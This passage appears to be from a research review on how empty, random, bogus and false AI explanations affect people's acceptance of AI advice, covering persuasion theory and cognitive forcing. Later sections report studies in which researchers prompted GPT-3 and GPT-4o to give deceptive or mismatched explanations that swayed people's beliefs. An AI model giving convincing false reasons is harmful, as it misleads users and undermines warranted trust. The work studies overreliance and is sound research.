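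Langer and colleagues concede that people at the copying machine may have been thinking, but about something other than the reason. For example, someone might have been deciding whether the stranger seemed polite.

### Critics and replications

In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), Valerie Folkes argued that people do listen to reasons. Three of the paper's four studies took place at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Both were phrased as reasons, so people who followed the script should have agreed equally often. The next two studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to replicate the original results.

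This is good evidence against the claim that any reason will do. It is weaker evidence about empty reasons, because "I don't want to wait" is not empty. People learn from it that the stranger is merely impatient, which could put them off, just as a junior colleague's gut feeling seemed to put off the students in Tzioti's experiment.

Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication, by Key and colleagues. They calculated standardised effect sizes from the results of that replication, the original experiment, Folkes's studies and two looser replications, one by Slugoski and one by Pollock and colleagues.

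| Experiment | What was compared with giving no reason | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Reasons, small favour | 0.87 |
| Langer and colleagues | Reasons, large favour | 0.13 |
| Key and colleagues | Empty reason | 0.67 |
| Key and colleagues | Real reason | 0.69 |
| Folkes | All reasons combined | −0.03 |
| Slugoski | Reasons, small favour | 0.15 |
| Slugoski | Reasons, large favour | 0.21 |
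| Pollock and colleagues | Reasons, small favour | 0.22, or 0.43 with an extra group |

The direct replication supports the original finding, although Key and colleagues excluded 34 of their 163 participants. The other effects are much smaller. In Slugoski's experiment, reasons helped slightly more with large favours than with small ones.

Heino and colleagues also ran their own trial with Finnish vocational students who had agreed to wear an activity monitor for a week. Each morning, 273 students received a text message reminding them to put it on. For about half of them, the message began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". These students wore the monitor for a median of 4,808 minutes, compared with 4,909 for the others, and the data rule out an effect of more than about 0.3 in either direction. This is a poor test of the original claim because the reasons were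 not completely empty and the students had already agreed to take part. But Heino and colleagues consider the whole line of research to be degenerating.

Doing someone a favour also differs from accepting a recommendation. Letting a stranger go first is polite whether or not the stranger's reason is good. Someone who accepts an AI's answer has to judge it probably correct, and rejecting it offends nobody. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes two experiments that fit this distinction. In one, placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust when people attributed them to a human, but not when people attributed them to a machine. In the other, they made the decisions of human content moderators seem less biased, but not those of AI moderators.

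### A nutrition app with empty reasons

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, did find signs of an effect with a machine. They made a mock-up of a phone app that appeared to calculate a personal diet, and asked 30 people to use it to plan a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother liked salad least and preferred to eat something else if this did not affect the result too much.

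Ten people used the app without explanations, ten with empty ones and ten with real ones.

| What the app explained | Empty version | Real version |
|---|---|---|
| Why it needed personal details | They "are necessary for the algorithm" | The algorithm uses them to work out calorie and nutritional needs and draw up a plan |
| Why it asked for age, weight and height | The algorithm takes them into account | The algorithm uses them to calculate figures such as body mass index and minimum calorie intake |
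| Why to choose the recommended meal | It will give the best result because the algorithm calculated it | It will give the best result because the algorithm based the calories and nutrients on the personal details |

The real version also stated how certain the system was about each recommendation.

On a five-point scale, the median answer to most questions about trust was 3 without explanations and 4 with either the empty or the real explanation. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who read the empty version and ten who read the real one. Eight of the ten people who read the empty version also felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data and reached its results, compared with six who read the real version and two who saw no explanation.

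Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad. Four people did in each of the other groups.

Eiband and colleagues report no significance tests for these results because the groups were so small. A difference between none and four out of ten is not significant by an exact test (p = 0.09). The identical results for the empty and real explanations are also weak evidence that the two work equally well, since with ten people per group the true rates could differ by about 40 percentage points in either direction. All the participants were German and had a background in IT.

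A bigger problem is that the empty version still made a claim about the salad, promising that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would make too much difference to her weight, so this promise was directly relevant to the choice of lunch. All four people who chose the salad after reading the empty version said they wanted the best possible result for her. They were acting on that claim, even though the app gave no evidence for it. A cleaner experiment would have shown the same promise to the group without explanations and varied only what came after "since".

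The experiment also cannot show overreliance, because neither the salad nor the alternatives were a wrong answer.

### Random and meaningless highlights

The hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan has much more data and a correct answer for every case. One group of 80 people saw the AI's verdict on each review with random words highlighted, and they agreed with the AI 73.4% of the time. Another group saw the same number of highlights, but on the words that had weighed most in the AI's calculation, and they agreed 78.7% of the time. Both rates were significantly higher than for people who saw only the verdict, who agreed roughly 65% of the time, judging by their accuracy. Random highlights therefore seem to have raised agreement more than half as much as real ones did.

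People who saw random highlights could still tell good advice from bad to some degree, since they accepted right recommendations significantly more often than wrong ones (p = 0.015). The gap was not significant for people who saw real highlights. The two groups may not truly differ, but there is no sign that real highlights made people better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

Highlights that make no sense can also lower people's opinion of an AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a label from a simulated classifier. The labels were right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the others. Some students saw only the labels, while others also saw red boxes that supposedly marked the parts of the picture the classifier had used. The boxes mostly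 covered features such as eyes, ears and snouts in the meaningful version, and background or nondescript patches of fur in the meaningless one.

Afterwards, the students predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new pictures right and estimated its overall accuracy as a percentage. By both measures, students who had seen meaningless boxes rated the classifier as significantly less accurate than students who had seen no boxes, although both groups had seen it make the same number of mistakes. Meaningful boxes did not raise the ratings above those of students who had seen only labels.

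The two experiments measured different things. The students never had to accept advice, and they could see at a glance whether a picture showed a cat, so their ratings do not show what they would have done if they had needed the classifier's help. The tasks also differed in a way that plausibly explains why random highlights helped one AI and meaningless boxes harmed the other. People know that a dog's face is a better clue than the grass behind it, but few know which words give away a fake hotel review. Even the real highlights included words that seem arbitrary, like "Chicago", so a reader could not easily tell when highlights were random.

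### Invented reasons for song predictions

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found no increase in acceptance from reasons unrelated to an AI's predictions. They call these bogus explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect how the AI works.

Their 80 participants each guessed whether ten songs from the Eurovision Song Contest between 1980 and 1998 had finished first or last. They could read the lyrics and play 20 seconds of the music. They then saw the predictions of an AI supposedly trained on artists' names, countries and lyrics, and could change their answers. There was no such AI, and the researchers had generated the predictions so that half were wrong.

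Half the participants also read an explanation for each prediction. To produce these, the researchers picked part of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this part had influenced the prediction most, and asked for an explanation. In one case, ChatGPT interpreted a line about having thought it was already too late as a sign of determination that would appeal to many people.

| Measure | Without explanations | With bogus explanations |
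|---|---|---|
| People who switched to the AI's answer at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Average rate of switching when they disagreed with the AI | 8% | 8% |
| The same, when the AI was right | 11% | 11% |
| The same, when the AI was wrong | 9% | 7% |

None of the differences was significant, so they don't show that bogus explanations made people more resistant. People switched so rarely that an effect in either direction would have been hard to detect. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, which also recorded a first answer, people without explanations switched in almost 30% of disagreements. Spillner and colleagues suggest that their participants may have become attached to their first answers.

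The groups also differed before they saw the AI's predictions. The group that would later read explanations spent longer on its first answers and got 70% of them right, compared with 63% for the other group. The explanation group therefore had less reason to change its answers.

Few people realized the explanations were bogus. Some mentioned things the AI could not have known from its supposed training data, such as a singer's emotional delivery, but nobody pointed this out. People who read explanations also reported somewhat more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 without explanations. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, but if the difference is real, the explanations improved people's opinion of the AI without making them follow its advice more.

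### The placebic control

Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers include a group with placebic explanations in future experiments, as medical researchers give some patients a placebo. If an experiment compares only real explanations with none, any increase in acceptance could come from what the explanations contain or merely from their being there. A placebic group divides the increase into two parts:

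real − none = (placebic − none) + (real − placebic).

The first bracket is the effect of giving any explanation at all, and the second is the effect of its content. For small favours at the copying machine, a real reason raised agreement by 34 percentage points, of which 33 came from the presence of a reason and 1 from its content. For large favours, a real reason raised agreement by 18 points, all from its content. With random highlights as the control in the hotel-review experiment, presence accounts for roughly 8 points and content for 5.

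To learn about overreliance, researchers would have to compare real and placebic explanations separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose real explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 60%. That increase could come from the presence of a reason or from its content. If placebic explanations also raise acceptance to 60%, people are responding to the presence of a reason, and rewriting the explanations will probably not help. If placebic explanations leave it at 50%, the content is misleading people, and explanations that expose more of the AI's errors might reduce the harm.

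The control has to match the real explanation in everything except content, including length, position on the screen and any statement of confidence. The nutrition app's control did not match, because only the real explanation stated the system's certainty. Four people who saw the real explanation and chose the salad gave the high certainty as their reason, so the explanation itself may have had little effect. Repetition could also make a control misleading. Somebody who reads fifty times that an answer is right because the algorithm calculated it will probably notice that the sentence is useless and may start to doubt the AI. The placebic group would then accept less advice than it otherwise would, and the content of the real explanations would seem to matter more than it does.

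Recent experiments have used placebic controls to study outcomes other than acceptance. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes an earlier experiment by the same team in which online workers learned to solve chess puzzles. Those who received explanations they could act on did significantly better on tests than those who received placebic ones, so the content of the explanations helped them learn. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, acted as judges. They were right in 45.0% of cases without explanations, 45.8% with placebic ones and 47.9% with real ones. The differences were not significant, and they concern how language models respond to explanations, not how people do.

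### Empty, random, irrelevant and false explanations

Researchers have used several kinds of worthless explanation, and they can use each to study a different question. The examples below are reasons an AI might give for calling a hotel review fake.

| Kind | Example | Useful comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | "The algorithm classified this review as fake" | No explanation | Whether the form of a reason raises acceptance |
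| Random | Highlights on ten words chosen by lot | Highlights on the words that influenced the AI | Whether it matters which words the AI highlights |
| Irrelevant | The guest posted the review on a Tuesday | A fact that bears on whether the review is fake | Whether people notice that a reason does not support the conclusion |
| False | The review praises a pool that the hotel does not have, when in fact it has one | A true reason that sounds equally convincing | Whether people can detect untrue content |

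Random highlights can influence readers through their apparent content as well as their form. They imply that the AI relied on the highlighted words, and some of those words will look meaningful by chance. A reader who sees "luxury" highlighted may decide that the review sounds like an advertisement. The increase in agreement that Lai and Tan found could therefore come partly from reasons that people supplied themselves.

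An explanation can also be irrelevant to a person but accurate about the AI. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) uses the word fidelity for how well an explanation captures how a model reached its decision. Nourani and colleagues point out that a classifier might use a patch of grass to recognise a dog, and a box around the grass would then be a faithful explanation. Students who lowered their opinion of such a classifier would not necessarily be wrong, since it may fail on pictures taken indoors.

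The Eurovision explanations were false about the AI, but they made claims about lyrics and audiences that people could weigh. Comparing them with no explanation tests whether invented arguments persuade people, so the result does not contradict the finding on random highlights. False explanations can persuade experts in other settings. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 specialists judged whether they trusted a model enough to deploy it. Misleading explanations led them to trust a model that specialists who saw its inner workings considered untrustworthy. The answers seemed to depend mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender.

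## The dual-process account of explanations as competence cues

Random highlights may have raised agreement with the hotel-review AI because people treat an explanation as a competence cue, a sign that the adviser is capable, and then check its advice less carefully. This idea comes from dual-process theories, which hold that people judge a message either by rules of thumb or by examining its content.

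### Two theories of persuasion

By the 1970s, psychologists had found that almost every feature of a persuasive message made people agree more in some experiments and less in others. An expert speaker, for example, was not always more convincing. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argue that these effects depend on elaboration, or how carefully a person thinks about the relevant information.

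Suppose the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. One person recalculates their taxes under the new system and lists the arguments for and against it. Another supports the plan because the Secretary seems trustworthy. Petty and Cacioppo would say that the first person took the central route to persuasion and the second took the peripheral route.

People take the central route only if they have enough motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when more is at stake. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) gives the example of buying a house compared with buying detergent. Ability depends on what people already know, whether they are distracted and how clear the message is. When either motivation or ability is low, people give more weight to cues such as the speaker's reputation and less to the quality of the arguments.

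The peripheral route can involve a lot of thought. Petty and Cacioppo describe an unprepared student who picks exam answers using rules such as "option 'a' is seldom correct." The student may think hard about which answer to pick without thinking about the subject of the exam.

In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann tested the theory with magazine advertisements. The advertisements contained strong or weak arguments for a product, and either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed it. The strength of the arguments mattered more to students who had a reason to care about the product, and the choice of endorser mattered more to those who did not.

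Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) describes systematic processing as examining all the relevant information, and heuristic processing as using a small part of it together with a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right". Motivation and ability again determine whether people process systematically. Heuristic processing is narrower than the peripheral route, which also includes changes of opinion that involve no rule, such as warming to a political candidate because of the music in a commercial.

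The two models differ on how the processes combine. Petty and Cacioppo expect cues to matter less as people think more about the arguments. Chaiken's model allows both processes to operate fully at the same time, with three possible results. A car buyer might take an explanation as a sign of competence and also read it. If the buyer finds that it gives the wrong mileage, the error can override the cue. If the explanation is vague, the cue may lead the buyer to interpret it generously. If the explanation is good, the cue and the argument may both make the buyer more willing to accept the advice.

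### From an explanation to a general rule

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, apply dual-process theory to AI advice. Their account has five steps:

1. The AI gives an explanation with its recommendation.
2. Checking the explanation would take effort, which people prefer to avoid.
3. The person instead takes the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.
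4. The person forms a general rule, such as "this AI usually knows what it is doing".
5. The person applies the rule to later recommendations without examining each one.

Good evidence supports the second step. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

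The evidence for the third step is weaker. Buçinca and colleagues write that some studies have demonstrated it, and cite the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. But that experiment measured acceptance, not whether people took the explanations as a sign of competence. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) more cautiously call the account a hypothesis in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

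Other researchers have extended the account. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) treats fluent language and an authoritative tone as further cues that lead people to accept what an AI writes. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues that explanations that take too much effort to analyze can make people fall back on heuristics. If so, adding detail to help people check the AI could make them check it less. The paper draws this argument from earlier work and does not test it.

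### What the account predicts

The two kinds of processing should make people respond to different features of an explanation.

| Change to the explanation | Heuristic processing | Systematic processing |
|---|---|---|
| Add one with little content | Acceptance rises | Acceptance changes little or falls |
| Make it longer but no better | Acceptance rises | Acceptance changes little |
| Replace a strong argument with a weak one | Acceptance changes little | Acceptance falls |

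Research on persuasion gives some support to the prediction about length. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite an experiment in which people who seemed to be processing heuristically agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three. Wood and colleagues expect the quality of the arguments to matter little to such people, because noticing that an argument is weak often takes careful reading.

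Distraction, time pressure and low stakes should all make heuristic processing more likely, and so strengthen the effect of the cue. A good test would therefore vary people's motivation or ability to evaluate the explanations carefully, as well as the quality of the explanations. Finding that people accept more wrong advice would not be enough to support the account, since a careful reader can also believe a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

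The fourth step leads to another prediction. If explanations give people a general rule about the AI, then showing explanations for half of its recommendations should also raise acceptance of the other half. If people respond to each explanation separately, acceptance should rise only for the recommendations that come with one.

Experiments described earlier give the account mixed support. The effect of random highlights fits heuristic processing, but longer explanations had no clear effect on point forecasts in the experiment by Gönül and colleagues.

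Jakubik and colleagues also found that the content of an explanation affected how much people followed the AI. They asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications, four of which came with wrong advice. Some people saw only the AI's recommendation. Others also saw how important each kind of information, such as income or credit score, was to the AI in general. A third group saw the financial return that the AI predicted from lending and from not lending. This group tended to follow the AI more than the other two did, especially when it was wrong.

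If only the presence of an explanation mattered, the importance scores should have worked as well as the predicted returns. But this was a pilot with about 40 people per group, and a forecast of profit or loss may be a stronger competence cue than a list of percentages.

### Agreement with a mistaken expert system

In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (1999), Dijkstra tested whether people who accept wrong advice have thought about it. Of 71 participants, 36 agreed with an expert system's incorrect advice every time. Compared with the 35 who disagreed at least once, they reported less mental effort, found the cases easier and did worse on recall questions. Dijkstra concludes that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system.

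The recall scores are especially useful because they do not depend on people's accounts of their own thinking. But Dijkstra grouped participants by whether they had agreed with the advice, so the scores do not show that shallow processing caused the agreement. Disagreeing may itself take more effort, since a person who rejects the advice has to find a reason and another answer. People who knew more about the subject might also have been better at both spotting the errors and remembering the cases. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to randomly assign some people a distracting task and see whether they accepted more wrong advice.

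People may also have a favourable view of computer advice before they read it. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave 84 people advice with the same arguments, attributed to either an expert system or a human adviser. People considered the expert system more objective and rational. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and used if-then rules, the format in which such programs often store their knowledge. Both the source and the format could therefore act as cues. But the experiment measured people's beliefs about the advice, and people who consider an adviser rational do not necessarily follow its advice.

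### Making people think before they see the advice

If people accept wrong advice because they do not think enough, making them think more should help. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with cognitive forcing, a method from medicine that interrupts quick judgements, for example by having a doctor work through a checklist.

Participants looked at pictures of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that tasted similar but had less. They made both choices from lists of about ten ingredients. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them by showing how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing another ingredient.

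Some people worked without AI. Others saw the recommendation and explanation immediately, in one version with a warning when the AI was uncertain. There were three forcing designs:

- People had to click a button if they wanted to see the AI's advice.
- They had to give their own answer first and could then change it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the advice.

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 online workers, who each used two designs, with 12 meals per design. The table combines the designs of each type.

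| Result | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrate, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made both correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice on both choices | – | 30% | 26% |

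Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance in the first choice, from 64% to 48%, but the fall from 30% to 26% for the whole decision was not significant. On meals where the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. The AI was right on 75% of the meals, and we can infer from the figures that people found the main source of carbohydrate in about 72% of those meals when they saw the advice immediately and 67% with forcing. This loss of about five points nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong.

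Buçinca and colleagues hoped that the forcing designs would make people engage with the explanations, but people may have thought more about the meals instead. The figures imply that unaided people were right on about 40% of the meals that the AI got right. Suppose people in the forcing designs had copied the AI on 45% of meals, whether it was right or wrong, and answered the rest as they would have alone. They would have been right on about 67% of meals with right advice and 27% with wrong advice, as they were in the experiment. So the results could have occurred even if nobody checked an explanation.

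People who saw the advice immediately did worse than they would have by copying the AI on some meals and answering the rest independently. To reach 72% with right advice, they would have had to copy the AI on just over half of the meals. They should then have found the right ingredient in about 23% of the meals where the AI was wrong, but they found it in only 8%. Seeing the advice first may have stopped some people from noticing an ingredient they would otherwise have found.

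The experiment also had no group that saw recommendations without explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations acted as competence cues. Forcing might reduce overreliance just as much without explanations. This is plausible because Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second pause reduced overreliance on unexplained advice.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the better a design prevents overreliance, the less people like it. On five-point scales, people rated forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 and 2.64), but did not rate them significantly lower for trust (3.72 and 3.91) or for how much they wanted to use the system (3.62 and 3.78).

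The evidence for the trade-off is more correlational. People who trusted or preferred a system did worse when the AI was wrong. This is weak evidence that the forcing designs were unpopular, because people who don't notice an AI's mistakes have less reason to dislike it.

### People who enjoy thinking

Need for cognition is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Petty and Cacioppo list it among the things that motivate people to examine arguments, so people with a high need for cognition should depend less on competence cues.

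In the carbohydrate experiment, the opposite seemed to happen. When people saw the advice immediately, those above the median in need for cognition picked the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for those below it. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this difference, but chance does not easily explain a difference this large.

However, both groups found the right ingredient in only 8–9% of these meals. People with a low need for cognition chose a different wrong ingredient much more often (38%, compared with 16%), perhaps because they paid less attention to the task in general. The gap in overreliance is therefore poor evidence that people who enjoy thinking are easier to mislead.

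Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% in people with a high need for cognition and from 50% to 37% in the others, but only the first reduction was significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefited people who already enjoyed thinking. However, the rate of finding the right ingredient despite wrong advice rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the first and from 9% to 26% in the second. The difference between the groups that they emphasize was in the rate of making both choices correctly, which rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second.

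In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) found a clearer contrast between the two kinds of people. They reanalysed two experiments in which 242 participants either approved loans or screened job applicants. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and an explanation. Some explanations showed how each fact about an applicant affected the recommendation, while others described the model's behaviour through rules or general patterns.

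Cau and Spano expected need for cognition to matter most when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Compared with the more general explanations, explanations about the individual applicant reduced overreliance from about 28% to 11% among people with a low need for cognition, but increased it from about 17% to 24% among people with a high need for cognition. The two effects differed significantly (p = 0.041).

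This result is fragile because it comes from only 133 decisions, or about 33 for each combination of type of person and explanation condition. The percentages also do not match the paper's regression coefficients. For job applications, the coefficients imply that the rate fell from 81% to 62% for people with a low need for cognition and rose from 67% to 80% for the others. The effects go in the same direction, but it is unclear how common overreliance was.

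Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking engaged more deeply with explanations about the applicant and used them to rationalize the AI's advice. If this is right, more thought can make overreliance worse. But they did not measure how people read the explanations. Every participant was given an explanation, so the experiment also cannot show whether the presence of one acted as a cue. People with a low need for cognition apparently responded to the kind of explanation they saw, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they noticed only its presence.

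Evidence on ability is also mixed. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, 529 people played a decision-making game with an AI assistant. Explanations swayed only those who said they were very unfamiliar with the task, as the account would predict. But the paper also reports that among people who said they were more familiar with the task, explanations led to automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine too readily.

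### Which studies measured thinking

Most of this research infers how people processed an explanation from whether they accepted the advice. That is circular if the theory is supposed to explain acceptance.

| Study | Evidence about processing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | Reported effort and recall | Lower among people who always agreed |
| Dijkstra and colleagues | Beliefs about the adviser, not depth of processing | The same arguments seemed more rational from a computer |
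| Buçinca and colleagues | Reported difficulty, otherwise inferred from answers | Almost identical with forcing and immediate advice |
| Cau and Spano | Inferred from agreement and need for cognition | No direct measurement |

The difficulty ratings in Buçinca and colleagues' study do not support the idea that forcing made people think more. People rated the task's difficulty 2.84 out of 5 with forcing and 2.86 with immediate advice. A task can require more thought without seeming more difficult, but a direct measure of effort would have been more convincing.

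*Show me the evidence* (2026) recorded how often people used an AI's explanations when they checked facts. Those who trusted the AI more used its explanations slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.26. If trust simply replaced reading, we would expect them to use the explanations less. But a trusting person might use an explanation to reach a decision without examining it critically, and so accept both the verdict and the reason for it. Some people with less trust turned to the underlying evidence instead.

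Better measurements are difficult because they can change what people do. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) points out that people may pay more attention to explanations if they know software is tracking their eyes, or if researchers test their understanding. Asking people how they reached a decision can also produce misleading answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes Jonathan Evans's theory that people first select information unconsciously, and then reason about what they have selected. Someone could sincerely report careful reasoning after considering only the facts the AI had highlighted.

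### Whether cues and arguments are different

An explanation can be both a cue and an argument. When an AI highlights a suspicious phrase in a hotel review, a reader may take the highlight as a sign that the AI is competent, and may also take the phrase itself as evidence that the review is fake. An experiment that only adds or removes the highlight cannot separate these effects.

Petty and Cacioppo's theory allows for this. They argue that the same feature can be an argument, act as a cue or change how much people think about the message. Kruglanski and Thompson describe an experiment in which people read arguments more carefully when they came from a socially attractive source, which made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. Explanations might similarly make people examine the AI's advice more closely. But such a flexible theory can fit almost any result after the fact.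 Researchers can limit this problem by setting people's motivation and varying the quality of the arguments, as in the experiment with magazine advertisements.

Careful readers can also accept wrong advice, for example if they find one of the law school arguments for a wrong answer convincing. Written rationales in the start-up competition may have persuaded evaluators with a coherent story. Defenders of the competence-cue account can reply that it need not explain every case of overreliance, but they then need evidence that a particular increase in acceptance came from a cue and not from a convincing argument.

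Research on persuasion is of limited help here. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, point out that Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments could differ from weak ones by describing more desirable effects of a proposal or by making those effects seem more probable. Desirability has no bearing on whether a hotel review is fake, so even if motivated people prefer strong arguments in advertisements, they may not be good at telling whether an AI's argument is true.

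Some critics doubt that there are two processes. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that people use cues and arguments in the same way, by applying an if-then rule to evidence. Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental expert, says that freon should be banned from household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener may reason that if something damages the ozone layer, it should be banned, while another reasons that if an expert says something, it is true. Both listeners draw a conclusion from a premise they already believed, although dual-process theorists would say that the first used an argument and the second a cue.

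On this view, persuasion depends on how relevant the evidence is and how easy it is to use, not on whether it is a cue or an argument. A distracted person could be persuaded by a short, simple argument but miss a complicated cue. The heatmaps in the electronics factory may be an example of easy-to-use evidence.

Psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul question whether the evidence supports two separate systems of thought. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports Magda Osman's argument that a single system, varying by degrees, would fit the evidence equally well. In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff proposed replacing Petty and Cacioppo's model with one based on people's capacity for attention.

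Petty and Cacioppo describe elaboration as a continuum from no thought to complete examination of every argument, and treat the two routes as its extremes. They maintain that the routes differ in kind, but the competence-cue account does not depend on this. A person could use a single form of reasoning to conclude that an AI that explains itself is probably competent, and then check its advice less often. To find out whether cues work differently from arguments, researchers would have to compare cues and arguments that are equally relevant, long and easy to understand.

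## When people use the content of an explanation

The content of an explanation can mislead people if it makes a wrong answer convincing. It can also help them if it contains a visible mistake or makes the answer easy to check. Experiments have found both effects, and which one occurs seems to depend on how easily people can compare the explanation with something else.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

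In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some saw only the verdict, such as "This is false". Others also saw a reason, which the language model GPT-3 wrote by completing the phrase "This is FALSE because" or "This is TRUE because". Everyone received a mix of right and wrong verdicts.

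Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs, especially when they came with reasons. For false headlines, a wrong verdict raised belief by 0.71 points and the reason added another 0.32. For true headlines, Danry and colleagues report that a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the reason lowered it by another 0.72. These last two figures may be too high because they come from a regression with interaction terms. If they are adjustments to the figures for false headlines, the falls were about 1.0 and 0.4.

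The researchers also sorted the reasons by whether they were logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be correct if the reason were true. If a headline says a mayor opened a bridge in person on Tuesday, "This is false because the mayor was abroad all week" is a valid reason, whether or not the mayor really was abroad. "This is false because the mayor is unpopular" is not valid.

When the AI called a false headline true, people's belief in the headline was 0.35 points lower if the reason given was invalid than if it was valid (p = 0.02). Giving a reason had raised belief by about the same amount, so invalid reasons seem to have been no more persuasive than a bare verdict. Danry and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed the gap in the logic, and recommend teaching people to spot such gaps.

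The result for true headlines fits this account badly. An invalid reason for calling a true headline false should persuade fewer people than a valid one, and so leave belief in the headline higher. Instead, belief was an estimated 0.31 points lower with invalid reasons, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Invalid reasons may have made people more doubtful of any headline. The comparison also depends on few texts, since the experiment used only 28 headlines, about seven for each combination of true or false headline and valid or invalid reason.

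When the AI gave reasons, its wrong verdicts changed people's ratings more than its right ones did. The reasons for the wrong verdicts weren't necessarily better arguments, because someone who already suspects that a headline is false can change their rating only a little when the AI agrees, but a lot when it disagrees.

People who reported more trust in AI were swayed more by wrong verdicts given without reasons, but trust did not detectably change how much further reasons swayed them. If reasons worked mainly by making the AI seem competent, one might expect their effect to vary with trust. People who said they knew a lot about a topic were no better protected, and after reading wrong reasons, they believed false headlines slightly more than other people did.

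### Wrong reasons for right answers

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 160 people in which the language model GPT-4o helped people tell apart three styles of architecture: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Its advice was always correct, but for one group the researchers prompted it to give explanations that did not match the style it had named, for example by describing features of Art Deco to support the answer "Art Nouveau".

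Each group had 40 people, who classified 12 buildings with the help assigned to their group and then six more without any.

| What people saw | Accuracy on the 12 buildings | Accuracy afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and a wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Because the advice was always right, people's accuracy with the AI is the same as their rate of accepting its advice. They accepted it significantly less often with a wrong explanation than with a correct one (p = 0.021), so at least some of them must have paid attention to the content. Acceptance was no higher with a wrong explanation than with none, so the mere presence of an explanation did not make the advice more persuasive here, unlike random highlights on hotel reviews. However, at 88%, acceptance had little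 room to rise.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations harm learning. On the last six buildings, people who had seen wrong explanations did nine points worse than those who had seen correct ones. This difference (p = 0.085) counts as significant only because the researchers set the threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. But the people who had seen wrong explanations did about as well as those who had seen only advice, and better than those who'd had no AI. It would be more accurate to say that people learned no more from advice with wrong explanations than from advice alone.

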